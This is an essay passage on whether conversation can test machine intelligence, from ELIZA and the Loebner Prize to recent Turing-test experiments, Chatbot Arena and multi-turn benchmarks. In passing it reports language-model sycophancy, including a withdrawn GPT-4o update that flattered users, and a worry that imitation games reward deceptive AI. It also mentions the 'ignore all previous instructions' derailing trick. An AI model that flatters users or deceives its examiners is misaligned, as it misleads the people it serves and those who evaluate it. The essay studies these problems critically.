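All of these figures come from comparing people with other people. Nearly everyone in the studies had broad intelligence, in that they could follow an argument, learn a card game and plan a journey. Interviewers had to detect fairly small differences between them. A test of machines has to detect the much larger difference between systems with broad intelligence and systems without it. An interviewer who can't tell which of two graduates is cleverer might easily tell either of them from a program that can only answer questions about train times.

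Weak correlations among job candidates don't prove that conversation is a weak test of machines, but they do mean that everyday experience of judging people gives us little reason to think it is a good one.

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay in The New Atlantis, goes further and denies that people use conversation to decide whether someone thinks. It argues that people assume on sight that any human being thinks, and use conversation only to judge how good or deep the thinking is. If a stranger talks nonsense, they conclude that he is stupid, injured, drugged or drunk.

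This describes ordinary life well, and it suggests that interrogators have had little practice at the decision the imitation game requires. Conversation may still be good evidence. People rarely need to check whether a stranger can think because they already know that nearly all humans can. When there is real doubt, as after a head injury, a doctor asks questions and listens to the answers. With a machine there is always real doubt, so the judgment has to depend more on the answers.

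In people, different mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on a test of reasoning will usually do better than average on tests of vocabulary and memory too. Psychologists call what these tests have in common general ability, or *g*. Because of this link, a conversation with someone can justify a guess about abilities that never came up in it.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, perhaps because they have similar brains and spend years learning about the same world. This doesn't necessarily hold for machines. A child who is unusually quick at arithmetic is likely to be above average at reading, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being able to read.

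An essay in The New Atlantis quotes Herbert Simon, the early chess programmer, as saying that he knew his friend was intelligent "because he plays pretty good chess", and that he knew a computer was intelligent because it played excellent chess. His inference about his friend was reasonable, if rather shaky, because chess players tend to be cleverer than average. He had no similar evidence about computers. The essay objects that, by Simon's standard, any tool that does a moderately complicated job would count as intelligent.

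Conversation is less exposed to this difficulty because it tests many abilities directly. If a machine explains a tax rule, corrects a proof and finds the flaw in an unfamiliar plan, the examiner doesn't need to assume that these abilities go together. The assumption matters only for abilities the conversation didn't test. After a good interview, an employer can reasonably guess that a candidate can also work alone for a week, notice her own mistakes and learn to use new equipment, but for a machine each of these abilities needs its own evidence.

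Language models' abilities may well be connected, since the same training covers many subjects, but there is no reason to expect the pattern to match the human one. Their training text also includes a lot of writing about work, so they might be much better at describing a job than at doing it.

### Testing the work itself

Employers can rely less on such guesses by giving candidates a piece of the job to do. Sackett and colleagues found that the methods that best predict performance tend to be specific to the job, and they favour sampling what a candidate would do on the job over measuring general traits. Yet they estimate that structured interviews predict performance at least as well as work samples. This may be partly because people who can explain a job well can usually do it. The same may not be true of machines, so work samples could be more useful for testing machines than for testing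 people.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published a test of this kind, the *Remote Labor Index*. It gives AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks with software, real projects that freelancers had done for pay. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Earlier that year, Jones and Bergen had reported that language models could pass as human in conversation. The ability to converse like a person was therefore a poor guide to whether a machine could complete a professional's projects.

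The low score did not prove that the agents lacked broad intelligence. Each project had originally gone to a professional in that field, and most people would also fail at most professions other than their own. It would be fairer to compare the agents with ordinary people who attempted the same range of projects.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and its competitor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. All three can converse fluently on a huge range of subjects, and a short chat would probably not reveal that Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as the others.

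Work samples also have weaknesses. Someone has to judge the results, which isn't necessary in chess, and developers can train a model on the kinds of project they expect in the test. Freelance work also leaves out much that a conversation can test, such as whether the machine can explain why it chose one design over another. An examiner could ask about that after the machine submits its work, as examiners question a student about a thesis, and the answers would help show whether the machine understood what it had made.

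## Whether conversation can be won by tricks

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for a single task, beating a strong human at chess. A programmer can design a chatbot just as narrowly, to convince the person who judges it. If tricks that work on judges are enough to win, a narrowly specialised program can succeed at conversation too, and the fourth premise no longer distinguishes conversation from games.

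### ELIZA

Programmers found out very early how little a chatbot needs. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that answered typed remarks in the manner of a psychotherapist. It works roughly like this:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", because people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind.
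2. It swaps "I" with "you", "my" with "your", and so on.
3. It compares the result with templates that belong to the keyword. One template matches any sentence that contains "I" and, somewhere later, "you".
4. It copies part of the sentence into a stock reply. Most templates have several replies, which the program uses in turn.
5. If it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or brings back an earlier remark.

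Suppose a user types "Sometimes I think you dislike me." ELIZA swaps the pronouns to get "Sometimes you think I dislike you", its template picks out "dislike", and it replies, "Why do you think I dislike you?" The user then types "My brother never listens." Because the script lists "brother" as a family word, ELIZA replies, "Tell me more about your family", and stores a version of the remark. Later the user mentions that it rained on Tuesday. ELIZA finds no keyword in this, so it may use the stored remark and answer, "Earlier you said your brother never listens." To the user, this looks like a shrewd guess about what is bothering them.

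None of this depends on what the words mean. If the user had typed "Sometimes I think you glorp me", ELIZA would have asked why the user thought it glorped them.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

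Many users did this readily. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. People now call this tendency to see human qualities in a program the ELIZA effect. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, takes the milder view that people interpret incomplete remarks all the time and couldn't hold a conversation otherwise, so the illusion comes from a normal habit, much as a magician's trick does.

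Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a tool for studying this habit, not as an attempt at intelligence. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that the program wasn't human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, complains that Weizenbaum co-opted Turing's idea. The two situations differ in an important way, because Weizenbaum told his users to talk as they would to a psychiatrist, while Turing's interrogator is trying to catch the machine out. ELIZA showed that a program can easily fool people who aren't trying to expose it.

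### The Loebner Prize

Judges in the Loebner Prize contests were supposed to be looking for signs that they were talking to a machine. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded this annual chatbot competition and promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, described the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where he was a referee.

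The organising committee, which Dennett chaired, knew that no program of the time could survive free questioning. It therefore limited each conversation to one topic and banned "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computing. Equipment failures left only two humans and six programs to judge, with about seven minutes for each conversation. Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the programs ended and the humans began.

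Both humans ranked above all six programs on average. But the judges classified a program as human in 8 of their 60 verdicts, and five of those eight were for the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know that much about him.

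Shieber's main complaint was that the rules protected the programs. The topic of Weintraub's program was whimsical conversation, which is a manner of talking rather than a subject, so nonsense was always on topic. The program gained from lucky replies without being penalised for senseless ones. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists had done no better than chance at telling PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, perhaps because real paranoid patients also ignore questions and change the subject. Weizenbaum replied to Colby with a parody, a model of a patient who never responds, which needed only a typewriter and no computer.

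After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules allowed neither. Before the contest, the referees had spent some time deciding what a judge could ask about Washington, using what one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane as a guide. Asking whether the city had many marmosets seemed odd, but asking about marmosets in its zoo was fine.

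Shieber also thought the prize encouraged the wrong work. He imagined a yearly contest for human-powered flight that began in 1492. Someone with big springs on his shoes wins the first year, and since nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, the other competitors build bigger springs. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

The organisers dropped the limits on topics in 1995 and chose judges who worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that the programs did considerably worse. Nobody can say how much of the decline came from the freer questions and how much from the better judges, but both changes made the test stronger, though the programs' intelligence had not changed.

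Jason Hutchens set out to win the 1996 contest with a program he wrote in a month. He read the transcripts of every earlier contest, as a chess player studies an opponent's games. Word-for-word repetition most often exposed programs as machines, so he made sure his never repeated itself. He also gave it long replies, which seemed more human, and jokes to answer the sums and nonsense words that judges used as traps. It imitated human typing speed and mistakes. An earlier winner, Thomas Whalen, had tried to narrow the conversation by giving his program the character of a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so could not be expected to discuss books, newspapers or evening television.

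Hutchens won the Loebner Prize, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. He called his programs "glorious hacks" and entered partly to show that something was wrong with the contest. Like a chess machine, his conversation program did one job well because its designer had studied exactly what the job required.

### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled a third of its judges in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language. Judges could attribute its ignorance to the boy's age, and sentences that made little sense to his imperfect English. When it had no answer, it often asked where the judge came from or what they did for a living.

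The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later questioned the program. When asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4", and it soon gave the same answer for an ant. Asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose right now. A 13-year-old boy would know the answer whatever his first language, so the excuse works only on judges who avoid such easy questions. Language models now often play characters too, under a persona prompt, but they can answer questions like these.

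### Calls to abandon the test

In 1995, Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the test itself was damaging the whole field of artificial intelligence. To win, in their view, a machine must hide any superhuman talent, monitor the impression it makes and lie whenever necessary, so researchers who take the game as their goal will build "an artificial con artist". They thought the test also made useful programs look like failures. People called an expert system "brittle" because it worked only on the task it was made for, although nobody would call a lawnmower brittle for the same reason. Hayes and Ford compared imitating humans to building early flying machines with beaks and feathers, and pointed out that flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped copying birds.

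They also criticized the game as an experiment. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, but psychology students learn early not to design a study that aims to detect nothing. The judge may have found no difference because there was none, or because she asked the wrong questions. The game also doesn't measure partial progress, since a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of his remarks would almost always lose Turing's original version.

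The point about lying applies only to imitation scoring. The point about partial progress is weaker, because an experimenter can report a win rate and see whether later machines raise it. But a judge can still ask the wrong questions under competence scoring, and a careless examiner can also miss a bad answer.

French had long argued that the test was too hard, and he called for researchers to abandon it. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he saw no point in building computers that make spelling mistakes to fool people, or in listing unfair questions about what it is like to have a body. He would be "perfectly happy" with a machine that admitted to being a computer and then talked well about romantic poetry or the financial crisis. His proposal keeps conversation but drops imitation, so it doesn't depend on his mistaken forecast about whether machines would pass.

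### The Winograd schema challenge

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test in which a program could not change the subject. His proposed replacement, the Winograd schema challenge, dates from 2012 and consists of questions about what a pronoun refers to. IDM's *Turing Test* gives the example of a trophy that would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too large. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that always chose the first noun would get only one of the two right. Levesque expected that a program would need to know something about objects and containers to get both right.

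The challenge lasted less than ten years. In its first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right, not far above guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 language models trained on questions of this kind were scoring above 90%. The paper does not conclude that machines had acquired common sense in general. The narrow format kept out jokes and evasions, but it also let developers train for exactly that kind of question, and researchers had by then built a practice set of about 44,000 similar ones.

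Neufeld and Finnestad, at the University of Saskatchewan, replied in 2020 that Levesque had removed the best part of Turing's test. In an open conversation, two speakers can work out together what they mean. If a neighbour says he cut an opening for a new window but it was too big, "it" could be the window or the opening, and a listener would ask which. A Winograd question tests only whether the machine already shares the examiner's understanding, whereas in conversation the machine may have to reach that understanding by asking questions and correcting mistakes. The interrogator can also include Winograd questions in the conversation.

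Neufeld and Finnestad blame the chatbots' success on how people ran the test. Turing allowed the machine to hide that it was a machine, but he never suggested that it should hide a lack of intelligence. He also called the questioner an interrogator and compared the game with an oral examination, so he evidently had in mind someone more persistent than a judge who lets Goostman change the subject.

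Aaronson's questions about legs support this. But if a pass counts only when the interrogator was good, someone has to define a good interrogator beforehand. Otherwise critics can dismiss any pass by blaming the interrogator.

### Public votes on chatbots' answers

Chatbot Arena, a popular way of comparing chatbots, comes close to what French wanted. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the website in 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The visitor then learns which models wrote the answers. Neither model has to pass as human, so this is a kind of competence scoring with the public as examiners.

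The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one chess players use. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a visitor prefers A's answer is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. A computer finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most probable, so it can compare two models that have never been paired. Unlike in chess, the winner is whichever answer the visitor preferred.

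Visitors are reasonable judges on the whole. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that public votes agreed with experts' verdicts 72% to 83% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. But visitors also tend to favour long, formatted answers, which a developer can exploit. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), an analysis by the site's researchers, estimated how much an answer gained from its length and from headings, bold type and lists, and found that length mattered by far the most. When the researchers corrected for style, some small models that wrote long, neatly formatted answers fell in the ranking.

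Flattery works too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), studied about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after a few days because it praised users excessively. The company had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had thought the update seemed off, but ordinary users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

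Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions in the lead-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, but the statistical problem is easy to check. If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives their measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

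New votes would gradually correct a lucky score, but they would not remove the advantage of choosing the version whose manner voters enjoyed most. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and that version took second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of data from the site. With the most data, its win rate on a test made from the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. Critics see the same kind of narrow specialisation in chess programs. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted.

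The operators tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode, and since 2025 the main ranking has corrected for length and formatting. This correction makes padding less effective but does little about flattery, which is harder to measure than length. The site has become a company, now called Arena, which sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Developers also increasingly report tests of finished work, such as the Remote Labor Index, where a friendly manner helps little.

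### Fixed rules and changeable judges

A chess program can specialise so successfully because the rules of chess stay the same. Whatever AlphaZero learned in its first practice game still applied in its last, and an opponent can't change the rules to avoid losing. A chatbot that specialises in fooling judges relies on their habits, which they can change during a conversation. For example, a judge can expose ELIZA by using an invented verb, or Goostman by asking about an ant's legs.

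Developers can prepare for the new questions, as Hutchens did when he wrote jokes to answer the old traps. But they have to broaden the program to handle each new kind of question, whereas a chess program can stay narrow.

Unlike a conversation, a game has a result that tricks cannot disguise. Shrager recounts that Weizenbaum's first paper, in 1962, described a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. A program that followed it kept up "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Its opponents might misunderstand how it chose its moves, but they could not mistake who had five in a row. A judge who has enjoyed a conversation may be wrong about both how the machine works and how well it did.

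An interrogator has to notice a trick before she can change her questions. Evasion is fairly easy to notice because she is still waiting for an answer, but flattery is harder because she thinks she has already had a good one. She can protect herself by asking about things she knows well, or by defending an opinion she believes is false to see whether the machine agrees. Visitors who vote on a website for fun have little reason to do this.

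## What controlled conversation tests have found

Experimenters can get clearer results than the Loebner Prize did by randomly pairing interrogators with machines and registering an analysis plan before collecting data. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report three such experiments, with 1,419 games in all.

### Jones and Bergen's three experiments

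The first two experiments used 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people who do paid studies through the website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a machine, and five minutes to question both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. The interrogator then chose one witness as the human and gave a reason.

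Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, were each tested with two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. The longer set added a persona prompt, which told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Picking the best of many versions usually inflates its score, as happened on Chatbot Arena, because part of a winning score can be luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by testing the winners with new participants.

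The experimenters gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only the short instructions. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by matching keywords, as the one weak opponent.

In the third experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, each lasting a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives win rates, the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

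| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5 with persona** | 69% | 76% | |
| **GPT-5 with persona** | | | 59% |
| **Llama 3.1 with persona** | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| **GPT-4.5 without persona** | 28% | 42% | |
| **Llama 3.1 without persona** | 26% | 47% | |
| **GPT-4o without persona** | 17% | 25% | |
| **ELIZA** | 18% | 27% | 17% |

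Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time, and Jones and Bergen use that rate as the pass mark. Across both groups in the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds with the persona and Llama won 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA won 23%.

Hayes and Ford complained that a judge may find no difference simply because she asked the wrong questions. ELIZA's low score partly addresses this complaint, because the same groups of interrogators, with the same amount of time, chose the human over ELIZA about four times in five.

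Tripling the time nearly tripled the number of messages, from a median of eight per conversation to 22, and both models still passed. Llama's win rate among people from Prolific was nine points lower in the long games than in the short ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What the interrogators asked

Eight messages amount to roughly four questions and four replies. So few questions would often miss a weakness even if interrogators chose them at random from all subjects. These interrogators didn't choose at random, and most didn't use the breadth of subjects open to them. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as the chess problem and the sum that Turing had imagined.

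Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, although French had expected questions about bodily experience to expose any machine. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, so those who did may simply have been more skilful. People who knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, did no better than anyone else.

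The reasons interrogators gave were even less like those an examiner would give. The most common concerned style (27%), such as a witness making a typo, and the flow of the exchange (23%). Some said they could "just tell". Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". An oral examiner would have taken marks off for the same gap, so a lack of knowledge can now raise a witness's imitation score while lowering its competence score.

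Some people chose ELIZA for a similar reason. It struck them as sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect a modern AI to be either.

### How much of the result is the persona

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its knowledge or its ability to solve problems. This is a serious problem for the test's validity as a measure of intelligence. Another is that GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 scored 59% and 56% in the fifteen-minute games, a difference well within chance, even though GPT-5 came out about a year later and is far better at mathematics and programming. At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could explain a tax rule or correct an essay and ELIZA could do neither.

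A low score is therefore very weak evidence that a machine lacks ability, as Turing accepted. A high score might still be good evidence of ability, and it is good evidence that the machine isn't a program like ELIZA. If a test had twenty rounds and required ten wins, a program that won 17% of its rounds would pass about once in 1,500 attempts. These experiments can't show how often a fluent language model without broad intelligence would pass, because nobody agrees on which models those are.

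A larger comparison suggests that the results for GPT-5 and Llama were not due to chance. In the preprint of *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, a study published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026, Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues gave people and machines six tasks, including captioning pictures and holding a conversation, and asked judges to tell the human and machine responses apart. A machine's success at passing as human had almost no correlation with its scores on conventional measures of performance. Simple programs built to detect machine responses did better than the human judges. General-purpose chatbots seem much worse at detecting them. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

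Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the pass. Every machine, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and a language model with none would immediately lose by saying it was an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model so that it needed no prompt. But Jones and Bergen do find it significant that the models couldn't work out how to seem human when told only that they were in a Turing test.

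They also argue that superficial tricks alone can't make a model win, though a superficial fault can make it lose. Each round compares the machine directly with a person, so to succeed it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets.

This argument is convincing for evasions like Eugene Goostman's, because an interrogator who has just had a straight answer in one window is less likely to forgive a dodge in the other. It is less convincing for slang. If interrogators expect people to type casually, a machine that does so can beat a person who writes in careful sentences, and direct comparison won't correct the mistake. Jones and Bergen come close to conceding this when they suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too. Style can't explain everything, though, because the models also had to understand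 whatever an interrogator typed and reply to the point for fifteen minutes, which ELIZA could not have done in any style.

They interpret the test as measuring how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, or how far it departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. That would explain how a machine could beat real people at seeming human. It also implies that win rates could change because people's expectations had changed, even if the machines had not.

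Under a strict reading of indistinguishability, judges should pick the machine as the human about half the time, so GPT-4.5's 73% is too high to pass. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If both witnesses were human, the more engaging one might also be picked in most rounds.

### A language model that failed

An experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had almost the opposite result. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and put the participants in separate rooms on campus. In 37 games, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, for the human.

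They also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, because on Copeland's reading those games set the pass mark. Interrogators identified the man correctly in 16 of them, so a machine would have had to mislead interrogators in 57% of its games to do as well as the men. GPT-4-Turbo did so in 3%. In a sample of this size, 57% is not distinguishable from chance, so the dispute over whether Turing's pass mark was chance or the men's success rate made no practical difference in this experiment.

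Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suspicion that short time limits produced the earlier passes. Five minutes shared between two witnesses does leave little time for either, and a machine can use it up with long replies. But interrogators with no time limit spent about 14 minutes on average on the game with the machine, and half of them finished within 12. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted 15 minutes. The length of a game at Canterbury also didn't predict whether the verdict was right.

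A fixed time limit may still affect the few interrogators who would have gone on much longer. Temtsin and colleagues advise anyone who has to book rooms to allow about 23 minutes for a game with a machine and 44 minutes for one with a man and a woman. They also advise never stopping an interrogator early.

The model and its instructions probably explain more. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the experimenters chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their prompt told it to be a Canterbury student and to answer "in formal language" in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. That is an odd way for a student to chat, and nearly the opposite of the relaxed, slangy character that succeeded in San Diego. The prompt also asked the model to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't delay its own replies, so the timing may have given it away unless the software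 added a pause.

Even so, the interrogators at Canterbury seem to have been unusually good. San Diego students picked GPT-4o, which had no persona either, as the human 17% of the time. If Canterbury's interrogators had been as easy to fool, a result as low as one in 37 would have come up in only about one experiment in a hundred. They had practised with the chat software, played only one game each, and sat in a quiet room without the distractions of an online study. Any of these might have helped. Testing the slang-using persona in the Canterbury set-up would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the interrogators.

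GPT-4-Turbo's failure shows that a fluent language model doesn't pass automatically, but it is poor evidence about current models, which are several generations ahead. Temtsin and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the result may generalise to other language models.

The same model can get very different results depending on the set-up, so a report that it "passed the Turing test" leaves out most of what determined the result. In an earlier experiment that Jones and Bergen describe, each interrogator talked to only one witness, with no human for comparison. Interrogators judged GPT-4o, which had a persona, to be human 77% of the time. With no persona and a human rival, the same model won 21% of its rounds.

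### Impersonating one particular person

The Personal Imitation Game used a much more detailed persona. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a language model could pass as the lead researcher when talking to his friends. The system, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could search an archive of 434,085 messages from conversations he had taken part in over about ten years. Its prompt contained his personality test results, a description of how he writes and a 2,400-word autobiography.

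The games lasted up to ten minutes, and players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as "What did I give you for your birthday?", because they would have ended the game at once. Thirty people played an all-human version first. Interrogators who knew both players picked the real one in 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would produce.

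Twenty friends of the researcher then played against the system without knowing that a machine was involved. In 10 rounds, the system and a human friend both posed as the researcher, and the interrogator chose the system in 7. In another 20 rounds, the system competed against the researcher himself, and the interrogator chose the researcher in 13.

Wellyanto and colleagues stress that none of these results differs reliably from a coin toss. With seven wins in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. A test would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 65% from 50%. The friends' observations are more informative than the score. The system overdid its subject's habits, using too many emojis and a favourite phrase too early in the conversation. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue, because the real man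 would have.

These friends were looking for a human impostor and had no reason to probe for a machine, so their task differed from an interrogator's. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the twenty said they had suspected it. The game also tests how well a player can imitate a particular person, which is quite different from intelligence. Most of a very clever man's friends could not impersonate him, and a system that has someone's old messages gets an advantage from them.

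### Grading the answers instead

Several groups have tested machines in conversation without asking them to imitate people. The most influential experiment is *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues. They took tasks that language models do well when given the whole question at once, and split each question into pieces. A simulated user revealed one piece per turn, and a computer marked the final answer right or wrong.

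Suppose a woman asks a model how much it will cost to hire a hall for a party, without giving any details. In her second message, she says that the hall costs £40 an hour and she needs it from six until eleven. In her third, she adds that she gets a 10% member's discount. The answer is £180, and almost any model would get it right if she put everything in one message. When she gives the details one at a time, a model may assume in its first reply that the party lasts four hours, and that assumption may keep affecting its later replies.

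*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that models scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several turns, and that the drop exceeded 60% on some tasks. Laban and colleagues also gave a model all the pieces in a single message, and it did nearly as well as with the original question, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Over several turns, a model's best attempts became only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The researchers concluded that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

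Many tests with several turns would miss this. *SeDT* (2026) points out that in most of them each turn is a separate task that can be marked on its own, so the model never has to combine what it learned in one turn with what it hears in the next. Christian's remark that a quiz would still work with its questions scrambled applies to those tests too. Laban and colleagues tested whether models could combine information across turns, which is what distinguishes a conversation from a quiz, and found a weakness that single questions had hidden. Small talk would probably hide it too, because an interrogator who asks about a witness's weekend rarely gives it four facts that it must put together.

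Researchers disagree about what the weakness is. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a failure to understand what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. They used one step to work out the user's intention from the whole conversation and restate it as a single complete instruction, and another to carry out that instruction. This recovered much of the lost performance.

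Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, fixed the problem by using each model as its own teacher. The teacher saw the complete question, the student saw the same information spread over several turns, and the student was trained to behave more like the teacher. Fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues report that even the most advanced models still did worse over several turns in May 2026.

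If a model can close the gap by learning from itself, it already had the knowledge the task required and was using it badly. Competence scoring therefore has something like a persona problem too, since the same ability can produce a good score or a poor one. But a competence score still describes something a user cares about. A person loses nothing by correctly guessing that she is talking to a machine, but a person who gets the wrong price for the hall has had a bad answer, whatever the model could have done with a better message.

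The repair may not work for every way a conversation can go wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work in which models also did worse when users changed their minds partway through, and other work in which deleting all of a model's earlier replies sometimes did not harm the conversation. Both findings are consistent with the idea that models give too much weight to their own earlier replies. These experiments compare each model with itself, so they don't establish how people would do. People also jump to conclusions when they hear half a request, but both people and models can ask a question before answering.

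### A wager on two-hour interviews

In 2002 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their version of the test would be much harder than any of these experiments. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the detailed procedure they agreed on. The $20,000 they staked between them will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

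Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The computer passes only if at least two judges take it for a human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

Two hours at the pace of Jones and Bergen's longer games would allow nearly 90 questions, enough to expose quite small gaps if the judge chose subjects at random. Small talk would be hard to keep up for that long, and judges could also give a candidate facts in the first half hour that it would need in the second.

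The test's weak point is that it has only three judges. A machine with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge has a 22% chance of fooling at least two of them, although it would also have to do well in the ranking. Three long interviews examine a machine in more depth than many short games do, but they measure its win rate less precisely.

The bet remains open, since the five-minute and fifteen-minute passes don't settle it. Barnett (2020) put the question to forecasters on the website Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. For a related question about a long test with well-informed, hostile interrogators, the site's median forecast is May 2029.

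### The dispute over human-level intelligence

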